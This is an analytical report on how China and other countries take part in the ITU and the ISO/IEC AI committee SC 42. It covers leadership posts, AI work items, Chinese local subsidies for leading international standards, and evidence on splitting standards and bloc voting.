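The 69% rapporteur figure counts Questions with a Chinese rapporteur or associate. Associates assist the rapporteur, so the figure doesn't mean that China led 69% of the Questions. Of the Questions where Chinese organisations supported work items, 51% had a Chinese rapporteur and 46% had a Chinese associate, with some having both. The figure is also not a share of the posts, so South Korea would score 69% too if it had someone on 56 Questions. Five of the 81 Questions had no listed leader, and leaving them out raises China's figure to 74%.

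Gong and Zhang report 89 Chinese rapporteurs for 2017 to 2020. There were only 81 Questions, so they must have included associate rapporteurs or counted several people on the same Question.

Submitting many documents does not guarantee leadership posts, as the optical networks Question shows. China submitted 374 contributions to it, nearly three times the American total, and had supporting members on 25 of its 70 work items, against 12 for the United States. But both rapporteurs were American, and Americans edited 31 of the items while Chinese experts edited 14. The number of editorships is also unlimited, so the distinction between limited and unlimited roles does not fully explain this pattern. American companies evidently could compete for the drafting work when they cared about the subject.

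This may also help explain why China looks so much stronger in the ITU than in ISO. Exovera suggests that ISO has no uncontested leadership roles for one country to accumulate. A sponsor that pays for each document or title can quickly increase its ITU count, even if the balance of power in the study group stays the same.

### Posts filled in 2024 and 2026

The ITU appoints its study group chairs and vice-chairs at an assembly every four years. The October 2024 assembly in New Delhi chose leaders for the 2025 to 2028 study period. About 1,500 people from 164 member states attended, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of 2024 International Telecommunication Union (ITU) World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)* (2024).

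China nominated 11 people and all 11 became chairs or vice-chairs, which Gong and Zhang describe as "100% election success". That total is less impressive beside India's. IANS's *WTSA-2024* (2024) reports that India also won 11 posts, up from seven at the previous assembly. India's posts covered all ten study groups and included one chair, according to News On AIR's *India’s candidates Elected in Leadership Positions in all 10 Study Groups* (2024). Each group has several vice-chairs, so a country that nominates one person per group can expect to do well. Counting only chairs would better show which countries won a contest.

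Gong and Zhang count 25 Chinese chairs and vice-chairs in 2017 to 2020, 13 Chinese leaders in 2022 to 2024, and then 11, but they do not explain which bodies each figure covers. The 13 is close to the total implied by Exovera's description of that period, which is about 12 posts: one chair, plus about one vice-chair in each of 11 groups. The 25 probably includes posts in other bodies, so the apparent decline may partly reflect a change in coverage.

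The ITU's scarcest leadership posts are its five top offices, which member states filled by election at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that they went to candidates from the United States, Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. China won seats on the 48-member Council, which controls the budget, and on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won no seat on either body.

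These elections depend mainly on diplomacy. The American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had no opponent and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026) reported that the contest for deputy went to a third round. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, won the top job in 2014 and 2018, so China's absence from the top five posts in 2026 is a change. But none of the five officials drafts AI standards, and their nationalities are weak evidence about which topics advance.

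### AI work items

ITU-T began its first AI work items in the 2017 to 2020 study period. Exovera found 28 items across 18 Questions, and 19 of the items (68%) had Chinese editors or supporting members. For 2022 to 2024, it found 19 items, of which 11 (58%) had Chinese editors.

The 68% figure includes items with only a Chinese supporter, while the 58% figure counts editors alone, so the drop does not show that China was losing ground. The 58% figure is also a snapshot from mid-2022, less than a year into the period, when one additional item could move it by two or three percentage points.

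China was stronger in some other subjects than in AI. In the same snapshot, Chinese experts edited 16 of 20 items on quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys, and 20 of 29 on 5G.

China's AI work was concentrated in a few parts of the ITU. Five of the 28 early items belonged to one Question on AI in multimedia, where China had proposed every AI item and both rapporteurs were Chinese. Without that Question, the Chinese share of early items falls from 68% to 61% (14 of 23). Most of the later items with a Chinese editor had only Chinese editors and supporters, so many may have been drafted with little foreign involvement.

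Two of the later items could affect what others work on. One, a roadmap of existing AI standards and the gaps between them, had a single Chinese editor. The other was a guide to standards for AI in connected devices, which editors from China Unicom and ZTE drafted with Koreans from ETRI and the university KAIST.

China was much less active in most of the ITU's AI focus groups, temporary groups that explore a subject before a study group takes it up. Exovera found heavy Chinese involvement in only two. In the group on digital agriculture, three vice-chairs came from Chinese companies. A Huawei employee chaired the group on AI's environmental efficiency, and Chinese experts led two of its three working groups. The ITU's other AI subjects included health, self-driving vehicles and natural disasters, where a faulty system could injure people. China often leads a focus group and then the study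 group work that follows, but it had not generally done so on AI.

Exovera's figures are now more than four years old, so breaking down AI work items by country and company for 2025 to 2028 would require a new count from the work programme. The New Delhi assembly passed the ITU's first standards resolution devoted to AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments agreed in Doha to advance AI standards over the next four years. The number of AI work items will probably grow, and China could support more of them even if its share of the total falls.

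Work on trustworthiness is especially easy to miss. According to the ITU, the assembly told Study Groups 13, 17 and 20 to coordinate their work on "trust" and "trustworthiness", so a search of one group would find only part of it. A database that the ITU launched in July 2025 may help researchers list published documents. The ITU says the database includes AI standards from the ITU, ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols.

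For each work item, a researcher should record the study group, the Question, the editors and their employers, the supporting members, and any of these fields left blank. It's best to save the entry before the item becomes a Recommendation and the names disappear from the text. The same rules should apply to every country, since a figure for China can't be judged as normal or unusual without comparable figures for others.

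Items with several backers also need a consistent counting rule. The guide on AI in connected devices counts as one Chinese item under Exovera's method, and it would also count as one Korean item. If each of its four organisations received a quarter of the credit instead, each country would get half an item, and national totals would add up to the number of standards under development.

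## Finding out what governments pay for

The records of SC 42 and the ITU show who held a post or backed a document, but not who paid for the work. Public funding is recorded separately, in budgets, subsidy rules and lists of awards. The most important thing to find out about each payment is what the recipient had to do to get it, because a government can spend the same amount on plane tickets, salaries at a research institute or a reward for a published standard, and each encourages different behaviour.

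### Five kinds of public money

Participation grants cover the cost of taking part, whatever the result. The European Union's StandICT.eu programme, for instance, gives fellowships to European experts who work on digital standards. Because these grants reward attending and contributing, they can support an expert who spends three years arguing against a weak draft as well as the person who wrote it.

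Outcome rewards depend on a result. Shenzhen's market regulator, 深圳市市场监督管理局, offers an organisation up to RMB 1 million (about $143,000 at RMB 7 to the dollar) for leading a new ISO, IEC or ITU standard, and pays only after publication. This creates an incentive to finish standards, while an expert who persuades a committee to drop a useless or dangerous one earns nothing.

Experts on salary at state institutes can attend committee meetings for years without having to justify each trip with a published standard. According to the Dutch think tank Clingendael, several specialised institutes are affiliated with Chinese ministries, including the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which focuses on AI standards. Salaries also pay for work that no reward scheme covers, such as commenting on other countries' drafts. The amount spent on AI is hard to trace because an institute would have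 to break down its staff's time by committee to reveal it.

Governments also pay organisations to host meetings and take on committee posts, including the administrative work of running secretariats, which few volunteers want. Shenzhen offers up to RMB 500,000 towards the cost of an international standards meeting in the city. It also offers up to RMB 600,000 a year for running the secretariat of an international technical committee, 400,000 for a subcommittee, and 100,000 for a working group's secretariat or convenor, each for three years. If an employee becomes chair or vice-chair of a committee or subcommittee, the employer can claim another RMB 300,000.

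Membership fees pay for a country's vote and its right to send experts, but they don't reward any particular person or result. Exovera found that China's national market regulator pays its ISO and IEC fees from a budget heading for foreign relations, which also covers foreign aid. The heading's share of the regulator's budget rose over the decade to 2022, especially after 2018, but stayed below 1%. The regulator does not publish detailed descriptions of the items under this heading.

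Some payments are hard to classify. *厦门市标准化战略专项资金管理办法* (厦门市市场监督管理局, 2025), which sets the rules for Xiamen's standards fund, lets an employer claim up to RMB 50,000 for each expert registered with an ISO or IEC committee. This resembles a participation grant, but the employer only has to prove that the expert holds the position, and the Indian lists showed that some registered experts stop responding to messages.

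The documents required from applicants are therefore a better guide to what a government pays for than the scheme's name. Shenzhen requires employment contracts, attendance sheets, lists of registered experts, meeting photographs and minutes, so its application files must contain much of the attendance evidence that ISO doesn't publish. An applicant claiming to have led work on an ISO or IEC standard must also submit the national authority's list of standards that China led. That list is the first thing to look for when checking the regulator's claim to lead 29 foundational AI standards.

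### What Chinese local governments offer

The most convenient source on local rewards is SESEC's *Translation of the National and Association Standard Subsidies* (2025), which covers 21 provinces, cities and zones. SESEC is a European project that posts a standards expert to China. The first seven rows below come from its translation, and the last two from the official rules. Amounts are in renminbi, and most are maximums.

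| Place | Leading an international standard | Taking part in one | Leading a national standard | International ÷ national | Stated validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 500,000 | None listed | 300,000 | 1.7 | None listed |
| Yunnan | 500,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 | None listed |
| Tianjin | 200,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 2.5 | None listed |
| Fujian | 1,000,000 | 500,000 or 200,000 | 300,000 | 3.3 | None listed |
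| Hubei | 300,000 | None listed | 200,000 | 1.5 | None listed |
| Dalian | 500,000 | None listed | 200,000 | 2.5 | Five years from 2024 |
| Shanxi development zone | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | "Trial", no end date |
| Shenzhen | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 2 | To the end of 2029 |
| Xiamen | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 3 | To September 2030 |

Sichuan raised its reward for leading an international standard from RMB 100,000 to 500,000. The Shanxi figure is 20 times higher than Sichuan's, and a translation is weak evidence for such an unusual amount. The Shanxi offer applies to one development zone, not the whole province, and doesn't show that the zone has ever paid that amount.

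SESEC warns that some of the schemes in the WeChat article it translated have expired. Qingdao's measures ran for five years from April 2017, and Dongguan's ended in December 2024. The Shenzhen entry describes a rule that took effect in October 2019 and was valid for five years. The entry mentions only a reward of up to RMB 100,000 for standards that industry associations publish. It omits the city's RMB 1 million reward for international standards, which is in the rules that took effect in January 2025.

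An earlier compilation, SESEC's *Provincial Measures of Subsidy Funds across China for Standardization* (2023), links to the official documents, and some of its figures differ from the later one's. It lists Fujian's reward for leading a national standard as RMB 200,000 instead of 300,000. For Hubei, it lists RMB 1 million for companies that lead international standards in high-tech fields, while the later compilation lists RMB 300,000 per project. These may be different schemes, and an AI company might qualify for the larger reward. Readers can use the linked documents to settle such questions and to check whether a scheme is still in force.

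Schemes differ more in how they treat organisations that take part without leading. These can receive 80% of the leader's reward in Yunnan, 50% in Shenzhen and Tianjin, 20% in Xiamen and 10% in the Shanxi zone. If several local organisations took part, Xiamen divides the money equally among them, but if the leader is also local, it pays only the leader. In Guangzhou, the 2024 call for applications from the city's market regulator (广州市市场监督管理局, 2024) covers only organisations that led.

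Comparing these figures requires a definition of "leading". In Shenzhen, the applicant must have played a key part in the work, and its proposal must form the core of the standard. The regulator judges this mainly by the post the applicant's employee held. For a national standard, the applicant need only be one of the first two drafting organisations named in the foreword. Xiamen reserves its top reward for national standards for the organisation named first.

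Xiamen also pays up to RMB 500,000 when a committee accepts a local organisation's proposal for an international standard. The organisation can claim the money within six months, long before anyone knows whether the standard will be useful. The rules do not require repayment if the committee later cancels the project. With the publication reward, one standard could bring in RMB 2 million, a quarter of it for the accepted proposal.

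Shenzhen and Hangzhou cap what one organisation can collect. Shenzhen allows each applicant up to RMB 5 million per year for developing standards, within a total fund of RMB 100 million. Hangzhou's rules, *杭州市质量品牌标准赋能高质量发展专项资金管理办法*, offer up to RMB 1 million for leading one international standard and limit an organisation that leads several international and national standards to RMB 2 million in total.

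Cities have also dealt with companies that divide one standard into several parts. Shenzhen splits a single award across the series. In Beijing's Haidian district, a series normally counts as one project under draft guidance from the district regulator, 北京市海淀区市场监督管理局 (2025).

### What they pay in practice

Awards can be much smaller than the advertised maximums. In Shenzhen, a panel of experts scores each international project. Projects that score 80 or more qualify for up to the full amount, those that score 60 to 79 qualify for up to 60% of it, and those that score lower get nothing. The regulator then scales the awards to fit the year's budget.

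深圳市市场监督管理局's *2025年度深圳标准领域专项资金拟资助合同类项目清单*, a list of proposed payments for secretariats and similar work, shows the effect of this scaling. The Shenzhen Institute of Standards and Technology was to receive RMB 57,393 out of a possible 100,000 for an ISO working group on conflicts of interest. Several industry alliances were to receive RMB 344,359 each, out of a possible 600,000. Both amounts are 57.4% of the maximum. If the same cut applied to publication rewards, leading an international standard would have brought in at most RMB 574,000 that year. For 2024 projects, 深圳市市场监督管理局 agreed to pay less, RMB 47,575.60 for each of several ISO working groups.

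District governments sometimes add to a city's award. In Shenzhen's Nanshan district, *南山区促进产业高质量发展专项资金* (深圳市市场监督管理局南山监管局) allows a top-up of up to 50% for leading a standard. But the district set the rate at 16% for standards that had won city awards in 2024, and capped the whole scheme at RMB 3 million. A company that received RMB 500,000 from the city would have received RMB 80,000 from the district, rather than the maximum of RMB 250,000.

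Not every city permits this. Guangzhou rejects projects that have already applied for or received the same type of funding from a district. In Shanghai's Jiading district, by contrast, 上海市嘉定区市场监督管理局's *嘉定区标准化扶持资金实施办法* (2024) requires projects to have approval from the city's fund to receive the district's RMB 300,000. A researcher should check both sets of rules before adding city and district money together.

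There is better evidence of money paid in Shanghai, where the city's market regulator distributed RMB 26.78 million to 131 projects in November 2025, an average of about RMB 204,000 each (上海市市场监督管理局, 2025).

The regulator names each Shanghai project but gives amounts only by district, so the size of an award is clear where a district has a single project. Chongming received RMB 500,000, and its only project was an ISO standard on fire-resistant ship cabins, so the full amount went to the shipyard Jiangnan. Jinshan's two projects, both Chinese standards for the chemical industry, shared RMB 200,000. The money is paid after a result, but recipients must spend it on standards work and report on it by the end of November 2026, so it also helps to fund the next project.

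### Awards for AI standards

AI accounts for very little of the international work on these lists. Shenzhen's proposed awards for 2024, listed in 深圳市市场监督管理局's *深圳标准领域2024年度专项资金拟资助奖励计划标准制修订类项目清单*, include 50 international entries, of which only one is plainly about AI. A Lenovo subsidiary was to receive the lower grade of award for taking part in that standard, IEEE 2937-2022, which covers measuring the performance of AI servers. None of the 50 came from SC 42.

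The IEEE standard qualified because Shenzhen rewards work in bodies besides ISO, the IEC and the ITU. The city's current list, 深圳市市场监督管理局's *深圳标准领域专项资金其他重要国际组织名录（2026版）* (2026), also includes the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force, the World Wide Web Consortium and 3GPP, which develops mobile phone standards. A search of Chinese rewards for ISO numbers alone would have missed Shenzhen's one AI award.

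The telecoms company ZTE had eight of the 50 entries, all with the higher grade and none about AI. Five were for 3GPP documents and three for the ITU. Established companies can evidently collect these rewards repeatedly.

Shanghai's 2025 list has no SC 42 standard either. It includes a centre for standards on embodied AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The project closest to AI safety is a specification by Tongji University for assessing the risks of testing self-driving vehicles on public roads, but that is a local standard.

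These lists cannot show that China spends little on AI standards. SC 42 published only eight standards in the year to September 2025, so a city could offer generous rewards for AI standards and still make no SC 42 award in a given year. Shenzhen also gives no publication rewards to institutions that the government fully funds, and the cost of their AI work would appear under salaries instead. Future lists may differ, because Hangzhou's rules name general-purpose AI as a field in which the city will support standards projects.

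### The premium for going international

Local governments nearly always pay more for an international standard than for a national one. Across the nine places in the table, the median reward for leading an international standard is 2.5 times the national reward. Shanxi pays ten times as much, far above the usual range of 1.5 to 3.3 times.

A company deciding whether to take a standard to ISO would compare the difference between the two rewards, rather than their ratio, with the extra cost of international meetings and a longer negotiation. When Sichuan raised its rewards, the ratio fell from 2.5 (RMB 100,000 against 40,000) to 1.7 (RMB 500,000 against 300,000), but the difference grew from RMB 60,000 to RMB 200,000.

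Subsidy caps can further favour international standards. Sichuan caps what an organisation can receive for national and industry standards at RMB 800,000 a year, but exempts international standards from the cap. Hubei funds at most ten national standards and any number of international ones.

By contrast, Shenzhen's grading reduces the premium for international standards. National standards don't go through the scoring panel, so the regulator starts from the full RMB 500,000. An international standard with the lower grade starts from RMB 600,000, only 1.2 times as much. In the 2024 list, 11 of the 14 new international standards led by Shenzhen organisations had the lower grade. However, under the current rules the regulator funds international projects first and national ones with what remains, so the premium could grow again when the budget is tight.

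### Do the rewards cover the cost?

A simple formula gives the cost of one expert's work on a standard:

cost = years × (share of working time × annual cost of employing the expert + trips per year × cost per trip)

Suppose an expert costs an employer RMB 600,000 a year, including overheads, and makes two trips a year at RMB 25,000 each. These figures are illustrative, and a researcher should replace them with local salaries and fares. Leading a project for three years would cost RMB 690,000 if it took 30% of the expert's time. Taking part for three years would cost RMB 330,000 if it took 10%.

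| Scheme | Share of the leader's cost covered | Share of a participant's cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | 29% | 30% |
| Hubei | 43% | None listed |
| Sichuan and Dalian | 72% | None listed |
| Yunnan | 72% | 121% |
| Shenzhen, lower grade | 87% | 91% |
| Shenzhen, higher grade | 145% | 152% |
| Xiamen, publication only | 217% | 91% |
| Shanxi development zone | 1,449% | 303% |

On these assumptions, many rewards would cover much of the cost without producing a profit. Yunnan's reward is unusual because taking part pays better than leading, which brings in RMB 100,000 more but costs RMB 360,000 more.

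The table uses maximum rewards and assumes that the project succeeds. A company that expected Shenzhen's full RMB 1 million would need at least a 69% chance of publication to break even, before allowing for the three-year wait. If Shenzhen paid only 57.4% of the full amount, as it did for other awards in 2025, the reward would cover 83% of the leader's cost even if publication were certain.

The result also depends heavily on how much of the expert's time leading takes. At 60%, the cost would rise to RMB 1.23 million, more than Shenzhen's maximum. Attending only online would save RMB 150,000 over the three years.

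*Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (Thompson and Montgomery, 2021) cites a far higher estimate for another body, 3GPP, where a year's participation costs a company $300,000. That figure may include the value of the engineers' time. Three years would cost about RMB 6.3 million, of which a RMB 1 million reward would cover 16%. But 3GPP holds four plenaries a year and even more working group meetings, while half the participants in SC 42's plenaries attend online. The estimate also covers a company's whole involvement rather than one expert's work on one document.

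Thompson and Montgomery put China's rewards at up to about $155,000 a year, which they call a pittance for Huawei but meaningful for a smaller company. Several cities now offer a similar amount, RMB 1 million, for a single standard. In Shenzhen, an organisation that leads several standards can receive up to RMB 5 million a year.

### Other governments

Chinese cities publish how much they pay for each result, but there is no equivalent list for salaries and travel budgets, so the long list of Chinese schemes does not show that other governments spend less. A fair comparison requires looking for all five kinds of money in every country.

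SESEC itself receives public funding from the European Commission and the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, alongside funding from three European standards organisations. Its expert, Betty Xu, gathers information on Chinese regulation and promotes European and international standards in China. The project's priorities for 2022 to 2025 include cybersecurity, smart cities and medical devices, but not AI.

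StandICT.eu matters more for committee work. Its AI share is the value of fellowships for AI committees divided by the value of all fellowships. A researcher would need to total the fellowships for SC 42 separately from those for the European AI committee, because only the SC 42 fellowships pay directly for work on ISO and IEC standards.

American companies have traditionally led their country's standards work, and the federal government has played a small role. Thompson and Montgomery proposed a partnership under NIST that would give companies grants to attend standards bodies and reimburse federal agencies for sending staff. They warned that travel costs alone could keep agencies from attending. Of the 36 federal bodies on the government's standards policy committee in 2021, eight listed no senior standards official and seven had no representative.

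A year later, Exovera recommended steady funding for American participation, money to host more meetings in the United States, and tax incentives and grants for small businesses. Neither study recommended paying for each published standard. These proposals show what American analysts wanted, but not whether the government spent the money. Readers can check that in appropriations laws and NIST's grant records.

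Whether a country's national standards body is public or private affects where public money appears. In Japan, South Korea, India and Canada, the body is a public institution, so its own accounts are a good starting point. The bodies for the United States (ANSI), the United Kingdom (the British Standards Institution) and Australia (Standards Australia) are private, so a researcher should search for government grants and contracts to them as well as spending by ministries.

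Public research institutes need a separate search. South Korea's ETRI, one of the most frequent backers of ITU work items, receives government funding, so salaries at state institutes are an important part of any estimate for South Korea. Government AI safety institutes, whose possible role in standards Fort examined, belong in the same category. Hosting costs can also be large, and India's would include the 2024 ITU assembly in New Delhi.

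ISO and the ITU also support participation by developing countries, through training and help with travel. But in the example above, travel makes up 45% of the cost of taking part and 22% of the cost of leading. A travel grant could bring an expert from Kenya to a plenary, but an employer or government would still have to pay for the months of drafting between meetings.

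## Working out what national delegates are told and rewarded to do

Rewards and travel grants show what a government will pay for, but they rarely specify which draft a delegate should support. Instructions on that usually come from the national mirror committee, which seldom publishes them. A researcher can still reconstruct much of a delegation's strategy from the committee's plans, the forms on which it reports results, its nominations for posts and its votes.

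Reading the plans before the results helps, because otherwise every post a country wins looks like part of a strategy, and the posts it wanted but lost go uncounted.

### China's AI committee and its goals

China is the easiest country to study this way because SESEC attends its AI committee's meetings and reports on them in English. One meeting drew more than 400 people, so the reports are good evidence of China's public goals but weak evidence of any private instructions.

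China has about 870 mirror committees for ISO and IEC work, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat of SAC/TC28/SC42, the mirror committee for SC 42. In July 2025 that committee had 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025*. Most of the working groups write Chinese national standards.

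The committee also had 106 experts registered with SC 42, including 23 it recruited in 2024. If nobody left, those recruits increased the delegation by 28%. SC 42 reports more than 800 experts in all, so Chinese experts would make up about 13% at most.

At the July meeting, the working group on international standards planned to submit more proposals to SC 42, take leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data, and turn more Chinese standards into international ones. The committee also wanted other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including its methods for evaluating artificial general intelligence.

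Its plan for 2026 was narrower. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the committee intended to lead international standards on generative AI risk, machine learning and "knowledge enhancement" (adding structured knowledge to trained models). Chinese experts were already leading a project on each of these subjects, so the committee could expect to meet this goal by finishing those projects.

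These plans follow national policy. SESEC's *Recent China's Standardization Development* (2026) lists a greater role in global standard-setting among the Chinese government's targets. In 2024, the industry ministry had set a more specific target of participating in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. "Participate" is loose enough that China might meet this target by registering one expert on each project.

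By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 standards and were leading five more in development. The six are 15% of the 40 standards SC 42 had published by September, and the five are about 8% of the 61 projects it reported as active. Only two of the 11 documents are plainly about trustworthiness, one covering controllability and the other generative AI risk. Another is about data quality, and none is about governance. Most of the others deal with computing methods or measuring performance, so China's record did not yet match its stated ambitions.

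The Chinese regulator said in November 2026 that China led 29 foundational AI standards. If SESEC's list is complete, at least 18 of these must belong to other committees or have started after December 2025.

SESEC reports that Chinese experts convene both WG 2, on data, and WG 5, but SC 42's officer table from September 2025 lists an American as convenor of WG 2. If the post changed hands late that year, China achieved its goal on data and the United States lost its only convenorship among the 11 that SC 42 fills itself. SESEC may also have made a mistake, and SC 42's resolutions would show which explanation is right. China had little chance of taking over WG 3, on trustworthiness, because its Irish convenor's term runs through 2027.

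China also coordinates across standards bodies. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes a meeting that CESI held in Beijing on 8 April 2026 for more than 30 leaders and experts from companies and research institutes. Huawei reported on SC 42, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute, covered the ITU. Alibaba discussed work at the Internet Engineering Task Force on how AI agents communicate and stay secure. Officials from the industry ministry, the market regulator and the commerce ministry attended, and CESI presented the national strategy.

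The companies and institutes seem to have divided the work of following these bodies. SESEC describes them only as giving updates, so the meeting shows that officials and companies share information and a general strategy, but not that anyone told Huawei's experts how to handle a particular draft.

Ideas also travel from SC 42 to China, as the project on generative AI risk shows. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to the international document and are the main drafters of a Chinese standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international draft's framework for the Chinese one, but one of them said the international technical specifications were unlikely to work directly in China. Many experts at the December meeting wanted to publish the Chinese version first. A researcher who later found similar wording in the two documents could easily and wrongly conclude that China had exported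 its standard.

### What Chinese officials count

China's national body, SAC, asks its technical committees to report each year on their international work. Exovera translated the measures on the 2017 form:

| Subject | What a committee reports |
|---|---|
| Posts | Chairs, vice-chairs, secretaries and registered experts in ISO and the IEC |
| Standards | International standards led, and those it took part in |
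| Votes | Votes due and votes cast |
| Meetings | Meetings attended, people sent, meetings hosted in China and people who attended those |
| Use in China | International standards that China has adopted, plans to use or considers unsuitable |
| Use abroad | Chinese standards translated, and those used by foreign standards bodies or in major projects |

The form measures activity. A committee gets the same credit for any vote it casts, whether yes, no or an abstention. The list omits comments that improved another country's draft and weak projects that the delegation helped to stop.

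Counting registered experts also gives a committee a reason to sign people up and no reason to remove those who stop taking part. Interest in AI may explain why China recruited 23 experts in 2024, but the expert count and rewards such as Xiamen's payment for each registered expert could also have contributed.

Individuals have a similar incentive, because China awards state prizes for work on standards. The draft rules that Exovera examined give special consideration to people who have held posts in ISO, the IEC or the ITU. A model charter for Chinese technical committees comes closer to an instruction, since it requires them to recommend Chinese standards for international adoption when SAC asks. It does not cover how they should judge other countries' proposals.

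Delegations describe their success in the same terms. China sent 29 experts to the November 2025 plenary of SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, in Chengdu, and SESEC reported that they had fulfilled all their "participation tasks". It mainly listed posts won, projects approved and reports delivered. This suggests the delegates had targets, but SESEC drew on a Chinese account written after the meeting, which may have left out any failures. The delegation was probably larger than usual because China hosted the meeting.

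### One standard or three

When officials pay for and count each standard separately, organisations have a reason to split one piece of work into several. Suppose a city pays RMB 500,000 for each international standard, and each additional part costs the company RMB 100,000 in editing, meetings and ballots. Splitting one standard into three would then cost the company an extra RMB 200,000 and bring in an extra RMB 1 million in subsidies.

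| Rule | Reward for one standard | Reward for three parts | Gain from splitting, after extra costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 800,000 |
| Cap of RMB 1 million per organisation | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| A series counts as one standard | 500,000 | 500,000 | −200,000 |

The cap reduces the gain from splitting a standard, but it would have to be RMB 700,000 or lower to eliminate it. If the cap applied to each year separately, the company could publish the parts in different years and still collect RMB 1.5 million. Treating a series as one standard, as Shenzhen and Beijing's Haidian district do, works better.

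A company that has reached its payment cap receives no more money for another standard, whether or not it splits the work. Exovera suggests that the most active companies may keep submitting documents after the payments stop. If so, they must have other motives, such as commercial interest or official recognition. None of the payment rules changes the national statistics, since a committee could still report leading three standards instead of one.

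The evidence that splitting happens comes mostly from interviews. The US-China Business Council, an association of American companies, spoke to representatives of more than 30 members and to other participants for *China in International Standards Setting* (2020). It concluded that subsidies sometimes led Chinese participants to divide their material into several proposals, but gave no examples or estimate of how often this happened. Exovera's statement about splitting cites the council, so it is not independent evidence. In *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, Rühlig (2023) also argued that China's emphasis on numbers encourages splitting, but noted that caps limit the effect.

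China's record in SC 42 shows little sign of it. Only two of the 11 documents on SESEC's list are parts of a numbered series, and they belong to different series. The number 4213 appears twice, but apparently because the committee is replacing a published specification with a broader standard.

A series of standards doesn't prove that a single standard was split up. SC 42's work on functional safety has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and an Italian convenes the group responsible. China is writing a nine-part national series on grading the intelligence of consumer devices, with separate parts for products such as televisions, glasses and earphones. Manufacturers of different products might reasonably want different documents.

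A researcher could test for splitting by comparing the scope, length and editors of the parts in Chinese-led series with those in series led by other countries. Short parts with the same editor, overlapping scopes and separate reward claims would be much stronger evidence of splitting than a large number of parts.

### How China came to lead work on smart cities

JTC 1's working group on smart cities is the clearest case of China turning an early proposal into lasting leadership. Exovera reconstructed most of the steps from the committee's records:

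1. In 2013, China proposed that JTC 1 look at possible work on smart cities.
2. That November, the JTC 1 plenary in France set up a study group. One CESI employee became its convenor and another its secretary.
3. In October 2015, at a plenary in Beijing, JTC 1 voted to create a permanent working group.
4. Chinese experts took the new group's leadership posts, and JTC 1 re-elected a Chinese convenor in November 2025, according to SESEC.

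The study group probably gave China its main advantage. Its leaders could help define the subject and become familiar to other delegations before anyone voted on a permanent group. CESI was also willing to provide both the convenor and the secretary, and other countries may have been content to let it. They still had to approve each stage, so China could not have created the permanent group alone.

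Exovera describes this as perhaps the most successful use of the approach, so it is a poor guide to China's usual results. Measuring the success rate would require a list of every study group China proposed, including those JTC 1 rejected or closed. In SC 42, the same route has brought China only the leadership of WG 5.

Researchers can now follow two new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. At Chengdu, JTC 1 set up a temporary group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, with a Chinese convenor. It also planned a workshop on intelligent unmanned systems, where a Chinese editor was due to speak and which SESEC reported would help to establish a permanent structure for the subject. If JTC 1 creates permanent groups on both subjects under Chinese leadership, the smart-cities case will look less exceptional.

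### Do Chinese participants vote together?

Chinese companies cannot vote as a bloc in SC 42, because China has only one vote. The allegation of bloc voting makes more sense in organisations where companies vote for themselves, such as 3GPP, or the IEEE in projects with company ballots.

The best-known case comes from a 3GPP meeting in Reno, where Huawei wanted the organisation to adopt polar codes, a method of correcting transmission errors, for part of the 5G standard. A Chinese academic whom Rühlig quotes recalled that almost all the Chinese companies had "coordinated tacitly" to support Huawei, and attributed this to nationalism. That account supports the claim that the companies voted together, but it doesn't show that they were ordered to.

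Other sources allege direct pressure. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021) mentions reports that Chinese participants had been forced to vote for Huawei's proposals, but leaves open how often this happened. Companies also told the US-China Business Council they were concerned that the Chinese government sometimes pressed participants to vote together on strategic industries. Neither source identifies a written instruction or counts the votes affected.

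Rühlig thinks people often overestimate China's unity, and describes state institutions as helping companies to coordinate rather than setting their priorities. Discussions SESEC observed in China's AI committee support this view. In April 2026, experts there gave an overwhelmingly negative response to a draft on programming different types of chips, because many large chipmakers could not meet its requirements. Chinese participants evidently oppose one another's proposals at home, though they may be less willing to do so in front of foreign competitors.

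In SC 42, the equivalent concern is whether other countries coordinate their votes with China. Clingendael reports that China sometimes persuades others to join it, and that practitioners have seen countries align their votes, which is officially not allowed. It describes European countries' votes as more mixed, but Teleanu found that European Union countries often act as a bloc and noted that American participants used to make similar complaints about European voting.

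Ballot records could help settle this, but a high rate of agreement between countries would not be enough. Two countries that each vote yes on 90% of ballots would agree 82% of the time even if they decided independently (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers should therefore concentrate on contested ballots and look for pairs of countries that agree much more often than their overall voting habits would predict.

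The common reply to claims about Chinese voting is that "Chinese actors rarely block anything". Exovera and Teleanu both report this, but Exovera took it from Teleanu's interviews, so they count as one source. The claim fits one case from SC 42, where China was not among the countries that objected in 2024 to balloting the Indian-edited reliability project. The United States and its partners also worked together at the ITU to stop New IP, Huawei's proposed redesign of the internet's basic protocols.

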